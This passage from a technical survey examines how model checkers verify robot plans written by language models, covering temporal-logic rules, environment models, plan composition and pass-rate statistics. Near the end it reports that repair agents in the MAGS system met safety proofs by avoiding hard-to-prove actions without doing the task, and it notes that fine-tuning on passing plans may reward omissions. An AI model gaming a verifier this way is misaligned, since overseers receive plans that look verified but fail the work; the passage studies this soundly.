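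The problem may affect one of the paper's reported successes. In one example, the fine-tuned model planned to wait for the green light and then turn right. The plan passed all ten rules, but it never mentions the pedestrians shown crossing in the picture. In a chain, those pedestrians belong only to the initial state. If the robot counts as waiting in that state, the plan passes the rule about pedestrians even if someone is on the road when the robot turns.

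### The same plan in a changing world

Bhatt and colleagues also include a NuSMV program for the left-turn plan. It has yes-or-no variables for the green light, the car, the pedestrian and the stop sign, and a variable for the robot's action. At the start there is a car, the light is not green and the robot is waiting. If the light is green and there is no car, the robot turns left in the next step; otherwise it waits.

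The program sets the pedestrian variable to "false" at the start but has no rule for how it changes. NuSMV lets such a variable take any value at every later step, so pedestrians can come and go freely, as can cars and green lights. The rule G(pedestrian → wait) now fails within three steps:

| Step | World | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | light not green, car | wait |
| 2 | green light, no car | wait |
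| 3 | pedestrian | turn left |

The plan omits a check for pedestrians, but adding one would not make it satisfy the rule. Suppose the robot turns only if the light is green and there is no car or pedestrian. A pedestrian can still appear at step 3, after the program has chosen that step's action based on what was true at step 2. Every action in this program responds to the previous step, so the fair test is G(pedestrian → X wait). The repaired plan passes this test, but the original fails because the robot turns at step 3 even if a pedestrian is already there at step 2.

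The chain and the program give different results for most of the ten driving rules. In the table, "red light" means "not green" and "opposite car" means "car".

| Rule | Chain of steps | NuSMV program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No moving forward on red | pass | pass: the robot never moves forward |
| 2. Wait for pedestrians | pass: none ever appears | **fail** |
| 3. Move forward if there is no sign or light | **fail**: the first state has no action | no variable for "traffic light" |
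| 4. Don't wait at a green light without pedestrians | pass | **fail**: the robot waits for a car |
| 5. Don't wait at a clear stop sign | pass: no sign ever appears | **fail**: a sign appears while the light is red |
| 6. No left turn with an opposite car | pass | **fail**: a car appears during the turn |
| 7. No left turn on red | pass | **fail**: the light changes during the turn |
| 8. Stop waiting at some point | pass | **fail**: the light never turns green |
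| 9. Always one of four actions | **fail**: none in the first and last states | pass |
| 10. No left turn on green with an opposite car | pass: the two never coincide | **fail**: a car appears during the turn |

The program fails seven rules, but only the pedestrian failure clearly points to a mistake in the plan. Rules 6, 7 and 10 fail because the world changes in the same step as the robot acts. Rule 4 forbids waiting for oncoming cars at a green light, which is a defect in the rule. The other two failures require a stop sign that suddenly appears at a traffic light and a light that stays red forever.

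An engineer can find vacuous passes with one extra check per rule. For example, if G ¬pedestrian also passes, no run of the model contains a pedestrian, so the pass on the pedestrian rule gives no information about how the robot treats one. For the chain, this test flags rules 2, 5 and 10. The vacuous pass on rule 5 is harmless because a crossing with a traffic light may well have no stop sign, but a vacuous pass on the pedestrian rule is a problem because every crossing can have pedestrians. Only someone who knows the real crossing can tell which passes are harmless. Vacuous passes also matter for training, because Bhatt and colleagues fine-tune their language model on plans that pass, which could reward it for leaving things out.

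### Grammar rules for waiting and conditions

An earlier method, GLM2FSA, lets a wait last any number of steps. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) tried it with GPT-3 in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*. The method produces a controller, a finite automaton that takes what is true in the world as input and outputs an action. Each step of the plan becomes a state. A parser finds the verb phrases, and the software treats each one as an action unless a keyword marks it as a condition.

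| Wording | Example | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| plain action | dial number | acts and goes to the next state |
| reference to a step | proceed to step 1 | jumps to that step's state |
| "if" | if no car, cross | acts and moves on if the condition is true; otherwise stays and does nothing |
| "wait" or "after" | wait for the car to pass, cross | the same as for "if" |
| "until" | stay until the car passes | repeats the action until the condition is true, then moves on |

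Treating "if" like "wait" works for "if there is no car, cross" but not for "if there is a pedestrian, stop", because the controller stays in the same state until a pedestrian appears. The plan needs a second sentence for the opposite case, which GLM2FSA handles with a separate rule.

Suppose the left-turn plan reads "wait for the green light, wait for the car to pass, turn left". The controller stays in its first state until the light is green and in its second until the car has passed, then turns left without checking either again. If the light has turned red in the meantime, the robot turns on red. The NuSMV program instead checks the light and the car together at every step, which is also a valid reading of the English plan.

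A plan and a rule may also use different words for the same action. A rule about "cross the road" does not apply to a plan that uses "walk across the road" unless the software treats the two phrases as equivalent. GLM2FSA queries the language model about every pair of phrases and merges those with the same meaning, which takes 190 queries for 20 phrases.

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, start instead from a fixed list of propositions and actions and ask the language model to rephrase its plan in those terms. They acknowledge that rephrasing can introduce mistakes, and their main example may contain one. Llama 2, an open model, ended a right-turn plan with "If it is safe, turn your vehicle right." In the rephrased version, the robot turns if there is no pedestrian on the right. The model checker then found a violation in which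 the light turns red and a car arrives from the left just after the pedestrian check. "If it is safe" arguably included checking for that car, so the language model may have introduced the fault when it rephrased the plan.

LLM2Automata, which Yang, Neary and Topcu (2024) present in *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, builds on GLM2FSA and adds conditions that the plan leaves unstated. For each action it asks GPT-4 for a precondition, which must be true before the action, and an effect, which the action makes true. The answers come in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. For "cross road", GPT-4 gave the precondition that the light is green and the pedestrian is at the crossing, and the effect of being on the other side. If a precondition is false, the controller stays where it is and does nothing. (The explicit conditions also let a vision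 model test them on camera images, which is the basis of a separate guarantee about perception.)

For the left turn, a precondition of "green light and no opposite car" would make the robot check both conditions again just before turning. That removes the fault in the GLM2FSA version. But if GPT-4 leaves pedestrians out of the precondition, the controller has the same gap as the original plan.

### Plans written as code

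Yang and colleagues used a conversion called Exe2FSA for their wheeled outdoor robot. It starts from a program, which a standard parser turns into an abstract syntax tree whose nodes are the program's keywords and function calls. Exe2FSA goes through the tree from the top, uses built-in rules to turn certain keyword structures into small automata, and joins these in program order. A call to a sensor function such as *pedestrian_observed()* becomes a condition on a transition, and a call that makes the robot act becomes an action proposition.

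Code is less ambiguous than English. When an "if" condition is false, the program skips the instructions under it, so nobody has to guess whether the robot should wait. An automaton built from code also describes the program that the robot will run, whereas an English plan needs another translation into motion, which the check does not cover.

Exe2FSA can't convert program structures it has no rule for. It can also lose detail when it maps function calls to propositions. For the outdoor robot, every call to *velocity_publisher()* becomes "publish velocity", whatever the speed. A program that stops the robot by publishing a speed of zero would therefore break the rule against publishing a velocity after seeing a pedestrian. For an indoor robot, every call to *go_to()* becomes "go", so no rule can forbid one particular room. The framework does allow different arguments to give different propositions.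 Yang and colleagues do this for *is_in_room("person")* and *is_in_room("backpack")*, and an engineer could do the same for rooms and speeds.

### What happens after the last step

The left-turn plan ends after three steps, and the "done" state extends it to the infinite trace that LTL needs. That state has an empty label, so it breaks rule 9, which always requires one of four actions. It also breaks rule 3, because there is no stop sign or traffic light and the robot is not moving forward.

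One remedy is LTL over finite traces, a version of the logic for runs that end. G then means "at every step up to the last", F means "at some step before the run ends", and the model no longer needs the "done" state. The initial state still needs an action, and "wait" is a natural choice.

The last step of a plan has no next step, so the operator X needs care there. Logicians distinguish a strong "next", which is false at the last step, from a weak "next", which is true there. The left-turn plan ends with {turn left, green light}, and rule 4 requires the robot not to be waiting on the following step. The plan fails this rule under the strong operator only because it has finished, but passes under the weak one. The weak operator suits rules that restrict what the robot does next, while the strong operator suits rules about something that must still happen.

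This remedy is for plans that always finish. A controller that waits for a green light may wait forever, and a check over finite traces does not cover that infinite run.

Another remedy keeps the infinite trace and gives the final state an idle action. GLM2FSA does something similar with a final state whose output is "no operation". To satisfy rule 9, idling must be a proposition of its own, and the rule must list it:

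G(wait ∨ move forward ∨ turn left ∨ turn right ∨ idle)

The model needs an idle action separate from "wait". If "wait" were the idle action, the robot would break rule 4 by turning left on green and waiting one step later. With a separate idle action, rule 3 and the pedestrian rule both need an exception for idling. Otherwise anyone who walks past the parked robot causes a violation.

With either remedy, the engineer must decide which rules apply after the plan ends. A robot that stops in the middle of a junction may have completed its plan. A check over finite traces ends there, but a model with an idle state can include a further rule, such as G(idle → ¬in_junction).

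### How freely the environment may behave

The environment model in the Exe2FSA work lets any combination of observations follow any other. A plan that passes the check therefore obeys the rule in any world that those observations can describe, provided that the plan model is right.

This conservative approach produces false alarms and large models. In their fine-tuning work, Yang and colleagues use ten observations, including three kinds of pedestrian and three kinds of car, so a model with every combination would have 1,024 states and more than a million transitions. They mention this option but build a smaller model by hand for each of five scenarios, such as a roundabout or a two-way stop, and then join them. Each smaller model keeps only the transitions that the real system supports, according to an expert or a manual.

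If the model contains every transition that the real system can make, a plan that passes the check also obeys the rule in operation. Any real run that broke the rule would also be a run of the model, so the checker would have found it. If even one transition is missing, the guarantee no longer holds. The argument also assumes that every action succeeds. Yang and colleagues suggest using simulator runs to test whether a model is complete. Such runs can reveal a missing transition, but they can't prove that none is missing.

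Hand-built models are easy to get wrong. To illustrate their method, Yang and colleagues describe a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The transitions they then list are green to red, red to yellow and yellow to green, which is the same cycle backwards. In that model, the light turns from green to red with no yellow in between. No colour has a transition to itself, so each lasts exactly one step, and the model rules out a robot waiting at a red light indefinitely.

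But the model often has to exclude some combinations of conditions. In Yang and colleagues' LLM2Automata paper, a robot arm must clear red blocks from a table and never remove a yellow one. The controller removes a block if it is red. If the model allows every combination, a block can be red and yellow at once, so the controller fails the check. It passes with the hand-built model, in which the arm must pick out a block and classify its colour before removing it, and no block it removes is also yellow.

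A safer way to get a small number of false alarms is to start with the permissive model and add restrictions one at a time, each with a reason that a reviewer can examine. For the left-turn program, the engineer can fix the stop-sign variable at "false", since this crossing has none, and assume that a traffic light is always present. Rules 2, 6, 7 and 10 can take an X, so that they test the robot's reaction one step later. Rule 4 needs an exception for cars in its trigger. The rule against waiting forever can state its assumption openly:

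G F (green light ∧ ¬car) → F ¬wait

This requires the robot to eventually stop waiting if the light is green and the road is clear again and again. With these changes, the left-turn plan fails only one of the ten rules, the one about pedestrians.

### Letting a language model write the model

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) use a language model instead of fixed conversion rules. They give it a description of a task and a plan, with one worked example, and ask it to write the NuSMV program and the formula. The program represents each fact about the world with a yes-or-no variable. An action changes these variables only if its preconditions are true, and a variable called *stage* steps through the plan. The formula is F goal, so the check tests whether the plan achieves its goal, not whether it obeys a safety rule. Only the plan's actions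 change this world, so there is no separate environment to model.

The researchers tested this on PlanBench, a benchmark for planning with language models. In its verification task, a language model must explain why a plan fails, but the researchers simplified this to a choice between valid and invalid. They also had the same language models judge the plans without a model checker.

| Language model and method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
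|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with checker | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5, with checker | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5, direct | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65% |

Precision is the share of plans judged valid that are actually valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the method recognised. F1 is their harmonic mean. With the checker, GPT-5 rarely accepted an invalid plan, and most of its errors were valid plans that it rejected.

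The F1 score of 96.3 percent excludes plans that received no verdict, mostly because NuSMV could not read the generated program. If these count as errors, GPT-5 with the checker was right for about 89 percent of all plans. When asked directly, GPT-5 was right for 99.6 percent and took a third of the time, so the formal step made the verdicts less accurate on this benchmark. Direct answers lack formal guarantees, as Ramani and colleagues argue, but a guarantee about a generated program is useful only if the program represents the plan. In several cases, GPT-5's program passed the check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do.

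Human-written examples also contain errors of both syntax and meaning. Bhatt and colleagues' left-turn program declares a variable called *green_light* and then uses *green_traffic_light*. NuSMV would reject this, and the repair is obvious. In the 2023 fine-tuning paper, the right-turn plan looks for cars from the left, but the NuSMV program printed for it tests for cars from the right. NuSMV can't detect this error, because a program that tests for cars from the right is valid.

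The formula F goal can cause errors of this second kind. It accepts a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it. It can also accept a plan with an impossible step, because an action whose precondition is false changes nothing, and the remaining steps may still reach the goal. GPT-5's high precision suggests that such cases were rare in this data.

GPT-5 produced far fewer unusable programs than GPT-4o, and newer models will probably produce fewer still. Ramani and colleagues did not measure how often the usable programs were faithful to the plan. An engineer can partly test faithfulness by deleting a necessary step from the generated program and rerunning the check. If the program still reaches the goal, it is not a faithful model of the plan.

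## Running the check, reading a failure, and joining checked plans

Once an engineer has a plan model, an environment model and a formula, they can run the check with a single command. It takes longer to work out what a failure means and to decide whether a robot may run several checked plans one after the other.

### Two programs that look only once

Of the two right-turn programs that Yang and colleagues checked, one broke the rule

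G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity).

It stops for a pedestrian and then calls *velocity_publisher()*, which makes the robot drive, without looking again. Stripped of everything else, the fault looks like this:

```
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
velocity_publisher()
```

In the plan model, the "stop" state has one outgoing transition, which the program takes whatever the camera shows. Three steps are enough for a counterexample:

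| Step | Camera | Robot | pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian | looks | true |
| 2 | pedestrian | stop | **false** |
| 3 | anything | publish velocity | |

Yang and colleagues describe the pedestrian at step 2 as a new arrival. But the model has only one proposition for pedestrians, so the same trace also fits a slow pedestrian who is still on the road when *stop()* returns.

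Looking once more after the stop would not be enough, because a turn takes many drive commands and someone may step out between any two of them. The program has to look before each one:

```
while not turn_finished:
    if pedestrian_observed():
        stop()
    else:
        velocity_publisher()
```

Every drive command now follows a reading with no pedestrian in it, so the formula is true on every trace.

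The other example is an indoor robot that must bring a backpack back from the lounge, where it asks people to load the bag. The rule allows it to ask only when both a person and the backpack are in the room:

G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask).

Yang and colleagues again had two programs, and one failed. In its counterexample, the robot asks when there is no backpack. This can happen if someone takes the backpack and answers "no", because the program then turns to the next person without checking that the bag is still there. In code, the fault amounts to this:

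```
if is_in_room("backpack"):
    while not loaded:
        if is_in_room("person"):
            loaded = ask("Please load the backpack")
```

The repair is to move the backpack test inside the loop and combine it with the person test: *if is_in_room("person") and is_in_room("backpack")*. The tests belong in a single condition because if the program checked for the person at one step and the backpack at the next, the person could leave in between. The loop also needs an exit. Without one, a robot that finds the backpack gone would stay in the lounge forever, which the rule allows.

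The rule lacks the "next" that the pedestrian rule has. The robot acts on the previous step's reading, so any plan that asks has a run in which the backpack disappears at the step when the robot asks. Under the published definitions, only a plan that never asks could pass. Yang and colleagues report that their second program passed and the robot carried it out successfully, so they presumably compared the action with the reading that led to it. Adding a "next" to the rule, G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → X ¬ask), fixes the problem and still distinguishes the faulty program from the repaired one.

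Both programs check a fact once and rely on it after it may have changed, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Some counterexamples don't come from a mistake in the plan. To find the cause, an engineer can feed the trace's readings to the program in order and compare the program's actions with those in the trace. If they differ, the plan model is wrong. If they agree but the real world could never produce those readings, the environment model allows too much. If the readings are realistic and the robot's behaviour seems acceptable, the rule needs to be re-examined.

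### A plan that waits for green

For a plan that waits until the light turns green and then turns left, a natural response rule is G(wait → F turn_left), which requires a waiting robot to eventually turn left. The plan fails the check if the environment model lets the light do anything. The counterexample is a single state, repeated forever, in which the light is not green and the robot waits. Rewriting the loop can't help, because the robot does not control the light.

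The usual remedy is a fairness assumption, which limits the check to runs in which some condition holds again and again. Here the condition is a green light:

G F green → G(wait → F turn_left)

The plan passes this version because, in every run where the light keeps turning green, a waiting robot eventually sees green and turns at the next step. NuSMV also lets an engineer declare the condition in the model, so the formula doesn't have to change.

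An engineer can easily assume too little. If the plan also waits for oncoming cars, it needs the assumption G F (green ∧ ¬car). The weaker G F green ∧ G F ¬car allows the light to be green only at odd steps and the road to be clear only at even ones. If a program checks the light at one step and checks for cars at the next, the engineer has to assume that green lasts for at least two steps, because otherwise every green light could fall on a step when the program is checking for cars.

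An assumption can also be too strong. Some traffic lights change only when a sensor in the road detects a vehicle. For such a light, the assumption should be the conditional G F detected → G F green, a form logicians call strong fairness. If a small delivery robot is too light to trigger the sensor, this formula does not guarantee it a green light, and the check will show that the robot may wait forever.

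A check that relies on a fairness assumption proves nothing about runs in which the assumption is false. If the light breaks and stays red, the implication above is true no matter what the robot does. The assumption also sets no deadline for the light to turn green. If the light has at least a one-in-a-million chance of turning green at each step, whatever happened before, the assumption holds with probability one, but the average wait could be a million steps. The engineer cannot confirm or refute G F green from a finite log and must therefore justify it from what is known about the light.

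In this model, the fairness assumption cannot rule out a safety violation, because any finite run can continue with infinitely many green lights. A run in which the vehicle has already driven at a pedestrian therefore still counts as a violation.

An engineer who doesn't want to assume that the light will eventually change can add a timeout to the plan. If the robot parks and calls for help after 300 steps of red, the plan satisfies G(wait → F(turn_left ∨ call_for_help)) without any assumption. The timeout makes the plan model larger, because 300 states, one for each step of the count, replace the single waiting state.

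### What the check costs

An environment model that allows every combination of *n* yes-or-no propositions, each of which may follow any other, has 2ⁿ states and 4ⁿ transitions.

| Propositions | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |

The combined graph can have as many states as the number of environment states times the number of plan states times the number of rule-automaton states. With a 12-state plan and a three-state automaton, that is up to 36,864 states for ten propositions and 37.7 million for twenty. For twenty propositions, just storing which environment states lead to which would take about 137 gigabytes at one bit per pair.

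A symbolic model checker such as NuSMV represents sets of states and transitions as logical formulas instead of storing that list. The formula for "anything may follow anything" is about the shortest possible, so the permissive environment is easier to handle than the table suggests, although the plan and the rule can still make the formulas grow.

A simpler way to reduce the number of states is to check each rule separately and leave out every proposition that neither the rule nor the plan uses. Leaving these out cannot change the verdict in the permissive model, because no proposition there affects any other. If a robot has twenty sensors but the plan and the rule involve only three of them, eight environment states are enough. In a hand-built model, a sensor that looks irrelevant may restrict one that matters, so the engineer has to check for such links before leaving it out.

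For small models, preparation can take longer than the check itself. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which the model checker SPIN planned overtaking manoeuvres for a simulated car. The check took around 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages between SPIN and the simulator took about three seconds. Chandler and colleagues built a stripped-down checker into the robot's code, limited its model to a temporary snapshot of nearby obstacles, and ran it in real time on a low-powered device. Whether checking is too slow for a robot at a junction, as Bhatt and colleagues argue, therefore depends on how much of the junction the model includes.

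### When checked plans are joined

Another way to save work is to check short plans once and combine them into long ones. Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to justify this. Take two models P₁ and P₂, each a plan combined with its environment, and add links from chosen states *q* of P₁ to initial states *q′* of P₂. According to the theorem, the joined model obeys a safety property if two conditions hold:

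1. P₁ and P₂ each obey the property.
2. For every finite trace *w* that is not a bad prefix, and for every link (*q*, *q′*), adding the labels of *q* and *q′* to the end of *w* does not produce a bad prefix.

They then extend the result by induction to any number of plans, in any order.

The theorem is correct for rules whose every violation shows in two consecutive steps. Condition 1 excludes a violation within P₁ or P₂, and condition 2 excludes one whose two steps fall on either side of the link. The driving rules that Yang and colleagues use meet this requirement because each forbids an action on the step after an observation. Their plan models also begin with a step that contains no action, so a new plan can't break one of these rules on its first step. They built a longer drive by joining checked plans for going straight and for turning, and the robot obeyed the pedestrian rule throughout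 the run they show.

Even for these rules, condition 2 is stricter than necessary, because it covers traces that P₁ cannot produce. Suppose the link leaves P₁ while the robot is driving, and let *w* be a single step with a pedestrian. Driving right after *w* breaks the rule, so the condition fails, even if P₁ never drives after seeing a pedestrian.

The theorem is false for rules with a longer memory. This counterexample is not in the paper but uses only its definitions. A kitchen robot has two plans and must never touch a plate once it has touched raw meat, a rule written as G(meat → G ¬plate).

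- Plan 1: start, touch meat, move away.
- Plan 2: start, touch plate.

Plan 1 never touches a plate and Plan 2 never touches meat, so each obeys the rule. The link runs from "move away" to "start". Neither step involves meat or a plate, so a trace that obeys the rule still obeys it after they are added, and condition 2 also holds. But the joined plan is start, touch meat, move away, start, touch plate, which violates the rule.

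The error is in the last step of the proof. Yang and colleagues divide the joined trace into the part up to and across the link and the part after it. They show that the first part contains no bad prefix and argue that the second contains none because P₂ obeys the rule. They then conclude that the whole trace has no bad prefix. This does not follow, because checking P₂ establishes only that the plan is safe for a robot with no history. For example, touching a plate is harmless at the start of a trace but violates the rule after the robot has touched meat.

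The abstract of a later version of the paper still claims that any combination of verified programs will satisfy the safety specifications. The kitchen example contradicts that claim too. The theorem would be true if it were limited to rules that only two consecutive steps can break.

A sound method has to carry the relevant history across the link. For a safety rule, a deterministic automaton can do this. It reads the trace one step at a time, always has exactly one next state, and enters a permanent "broken" state as soon as the trace becomes a bad prefix. Its current state records everything about the past that the rule still depends on. The procedure is then:

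1. Build this automaton for the rule.
2. Check every plan once from each automaton state except "broken". If the plan can't reach "broken", record every state the automaton may be in when the plan ends.
3. Join two plans only if the later one is safe from every state in which the earlier one may end.

Suppose the kitchen rule is more realistic and allows plates again after washing: G(meat → (¬plate W wash)). Its automaton has the states "clean", "contaminated" and "broken", and three short plans give these results:

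| Plan | Starting clean | Starting contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| touch meat, move away | ends contaminated | ends contaminated |
| touch plate | ends clean | **breaks the rule** |
| wash | ends clean | ends clean |

The table rules out meat followed directly by a plate but permits meat, wash, plate. With twenty plans, forty such checks cover all 3.2 million possible sequences of five plans. The method also accepts combinations that the theorem excludes. For example, suppose a drone must not visit the black room before the orange room. A plan that visits only the black room fails the check on its own, but it is allowed after a plan that has visited the orange room.

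In the worst case, the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but common patterns need only a few states. If the environment model is restricted, the engineer must also carry its state from one plan to the next. For example, if yellow always follows green, a plan that begins after a green light cannot assume a red one. Response rules need separate treatment because a plan that touches meat and then ends fails G(meat → F wash) on its own but passes when a washing plan follows it. If an earlier plan waits forever, later plans never start.

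A similar condition applies to a robot's physical position. *Planning to Stop* (2026) divides a robot's motion into segments and computes where each may begin and end. Two segments join safely if every position and motion the earlier one can end with lies within the range validated for the start of the later one. The segments must also cover an emergency stop at any permitted moment, because checking the final braking manoeuvre does not show that the robot can stop safely halfway through.

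An algorithm should compute these exit conditions where possible, since language models have been poor at writing them. *Local Success Does Not Compose*, a 2026 conference paper, tested leading models on programs in Dafny, a language whose compiler proves that code meets its specification. On earlier benchmarks with single functions, the models produced code that passed verification more than 58 percent of the time. On chains of two to five functions, whose specifications had to fit together, the strongest model solved only 2 percent of the problems, with eight attempts at each. The test used ordinary programs, not robot plans, but joining plans also requires stating what each part guarantees to the next.

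### After a failure

When a plan fails the check, the obvious response is to return the counterexample to the language model and ask for a new plan. In Yang and colleagues' method, a person reads the counterexample and adds worked examples to the prompt. Yang and colleagues also fine-tune the model on plans that pass. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's farm robot system returns the counterexample to the model without a person's help and allows ten retries. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, another 2026 conference paper, presents a verifier that gives the planner the cause of each failure instead of only rejecting the plan. For the right-turn program, the message might be: "A pedestrian was present while you were stopped, and you then called *velocity_publisher()* without looking again."

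It is unclear how much the explanation helps. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on planning problems and two kinds of puzzle. It did much worse when it criticised its own answers and much better when a reliable external program checked them. But asking again after each rejection, without explaining the error, preserved most of the improvement. The finding about self-criticism may not apply to newer models, since GPT-5 judged 99.6 percent of plans correctly in Ramani and colleagues' test. Retrying helps partly because each attempt is another chance to pass. If each new plan has a 30 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten will pass.

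Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad plan gets through because of a gap in the rules. The easiest way to satisfy the pedestrian rule is to delete every call to *velocity_publisher()*, which leaves a robot that never turns. *MAGS* (2026) reports this kind of behaviour in a system whose language-model agents translate programs into a verifiable form and repair them until the proof succeeds. When the programs controlled robots, the repair agents often chose policies that met the safety conditions by avoiding any action whose effects were hard to prove safe, but did not carry out the task. The researchers added simple success conditions to discourage this. The problem did not appear in their other experiments, where all 100 graphics-processor programs and all 100 terminal programs still passed their functional tests after repair.

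For the right turn, a suitable success condition is G F ¬pedestrian → F publish velocity, which requires the robot to drive at some point if the road keeps clearing. After a repair, the engineer should also recheck the plan against every other rule. For example, adding stops could satisfy the pedestrian rule but break another of Yang and colleagues' rules, which forbids stopping on the step after the robot sees a stop sign with no car or pedestrian around.

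The alternative is to generate the plan from the formula, as LIMP does. Quartey and colleagues illustrate it with an instruction to carry a green plush toy to a nearby whiteboard while watching out for another robot that stands in front of the toy. A language model translates this into

F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E))),

where A means being near the toy, B picking it up, C being near the whiteboard, D being near the other robot, and E releasing the toy at the whiteboard. Software converts the formula into a finite automaton and chooses a path from its initial state to an accepting one. Each transition on the path becomes a leg of the journey or a manipulation skill. For each leg, LIMP marks the regions to reach and to avoid on a map, and a motion planner finds a route.

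The resulting plan satisfies the formula by construction, but the formula is weaker than the instruction. It forbids being near the other robot only at the moment of reaching the whiteboard, so a robot that passed close to it on the way would still comply. Keeping clear for the whole trip would require an "until", such as ¬D U C. In practice LIMP's robot probably does keep clear, because the motion planner treats the marked region as an obstacle during that leg. If the planner did not, a model checker that tested the route against the formula would not detect the omission.

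Chandler and colleagues generate plans with the model checker itself. They give it a formula stating that no path leads past the obstacle. If the formula is false, the checker returns a path past the obstacle as a counterexample, and the robot follows it. Their method assumes that the surroundings stay still and that errors in sensing and movement remain within known limits. It handles only local obstacles and does not steer the robot towards a goal.

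LIMP also plans on a map made from images that the robot took earlier. Neither system performs reactive synthesis, which means computing a strategy for everything that other people and vehicles might do. For LTL, this can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Checking a program that a language model has already written avoids this computation, and the program can still react to what the robot's sensors detect.

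## How often a model's plans pass

The pass rate is the simplest probability an engineer can calculate from a model checker's verdicts. If 18 of 20 sampled plans pass, the estimated pass rate is 0.90, but with so few plans the true rate could be much lower.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, shows how much lower the true pass rate could be. For 18 passes in 20, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. A model whose true rate was at the lower end would have a 2.5 percent chance of getting 18 or more passes, and one at the upper end would have the same chance of getting 18 or fewer. If the plans are independent, at least 95 percent of intervals built this way contain the true rate, whatever it is.

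A safety claim needs only a lower bound on the pass rate. If all *n* plans pass, the 95 percent lower bound is 0.05^(1/n), the pass rate at which *n* passes in a row would have a 5 percent chance. If 20 out of 20 plans pass, the bound is 0.86. To claim a pass rate of at least 0.99 with the same confidence, an engineer needs 299 plans without a failure, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Plans needed if none fails | Plans needed if one fails |
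|---|---|---|
| at least 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| at least 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| at least 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| at least 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The engineer has to choose the number of plans in advance. Suppose the engineer accepts the model if none of 299 plans fails, but after one failure continues to 473 plans and accepts the model if there is no second failure. A model whose true pass rate is just under 0.99 then has a 7.6 percent chance of being accepted, instead of 5 percent.

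### What the rate describes

A pass rate applies only to new plans from the same model, using the same prompt and tasks drawn the same way as the test tasks. If a robot runs only plans that have already passed, a pass rate of 0.90 means only that it discards one plan in ten. For an unchecked plan, the rate is a reasonable first estimate of its chance of passing, but that estimate is the same for every plan from the model, so FMDP also uses the model's confidence in the individual plan.

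Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, trained small open models to write plans that obey safety constraints, such as a required order for stacking blocks. They checked the plans with VAL, a program that steps through a plan and tests its actions, the constraints and the goal. With 50 test problems in each of four domains, the results for their best model, Qwen3-14B, allow exact intervals:

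| Domain | Plans that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 44 of 50 | 75.7–95.5% |
| Ferry (transporting cars) | 48 of 50 | 86.3–99.5% |
| Grippers (moving objects between rooms) | 49 of 50 | 89.4–99.9% |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 50 of 50 | 92.9–100% |

A model that fails on one plan in fifteen could still get the perfect score in the last row. The rates are also only for problems written in PDDL, the planning language Fan and colleagues used to train the model. When they gave it the Blocksworld problems in ordinary English, passes fell from 44 to 37, and plans that broke a safety constraint rose from zero to four.

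### Many plans for one task

Sampling more plans for the same task does not replace testing more tasks. Suppose a model writes 20 plans for each of ten tasks, and all the plans pass on nine tasks and none pass on the tenth. Treating the 200 plans as independent gives an interval of 0.85 to 0.94 for the pass rate. But the plans for each task passed or failed together, so there are effectively only ten results, nine of them passes. The interval for 9 in 10 runs from 0.55 to nearly 1.

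Real cases are usually less extreme. If the results of two plans for the same task have a correlation ρ, then *m* plans for each of *t* tasks are worth about

tm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent plans. With ten tasks, 20 plans each and ρ = 0.5, the 200 plans are worth about 19.

A model's failures can cluster strongly on particular problems. Fan and colleagues combined their model with SafePilot, a system that reports errors to the model and asks for another plan, apparently up to five times. Three of the 50 problems still went unsolved. If every attempt had an independent 88 percent chance of passing, as the Blocksworld result might suggest, only about one problem in 40,000 would remain unsolved, so those three failures were not just bad luck.

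### Fine-tuning on passing plans

An engineer can also use the checker's verdicts to improve the language model. In their 2024 work on robot programs, Yang and colleagues sampled several programs per task and fine-tuned the model on those that passed every rule. The training set had 100 examples, each pairing a random driving task, such as "go straight 10 meters", with a program that passed. The three rules were the pedestrian rule, the same rule for cars, and the rule against stopping at a stop sign when the road is clear.

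On a separate set of driving tasks for the same robot, fine-tuning raised the probability of satisfying each rule by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. Training took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Adding one worked example to the prompt, without any training, did equally well.

Yang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on an indoor robot and a robot dog, using one task per robot and 20 plans per task. The probability of satisfying the rules rose by 30 percent on average, and they conclude that the benefit extends to "tasks in any robot system". Two tasks are too few to support that conclusion. Even for a single task, results from 20 plans can vary a lot by chance. If 10 of 20 plans passed before training and 16 of 20 afterwards, the intervals would be 0.27 to 0.73 and 0.56 to 0.94, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in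 ten. It is also unclear whether both robots were new to the model, because the text describes the indoor robot's rule as unseen but the results caption lists it among the training rules.

### Satisfying most rules and satisfying all of them

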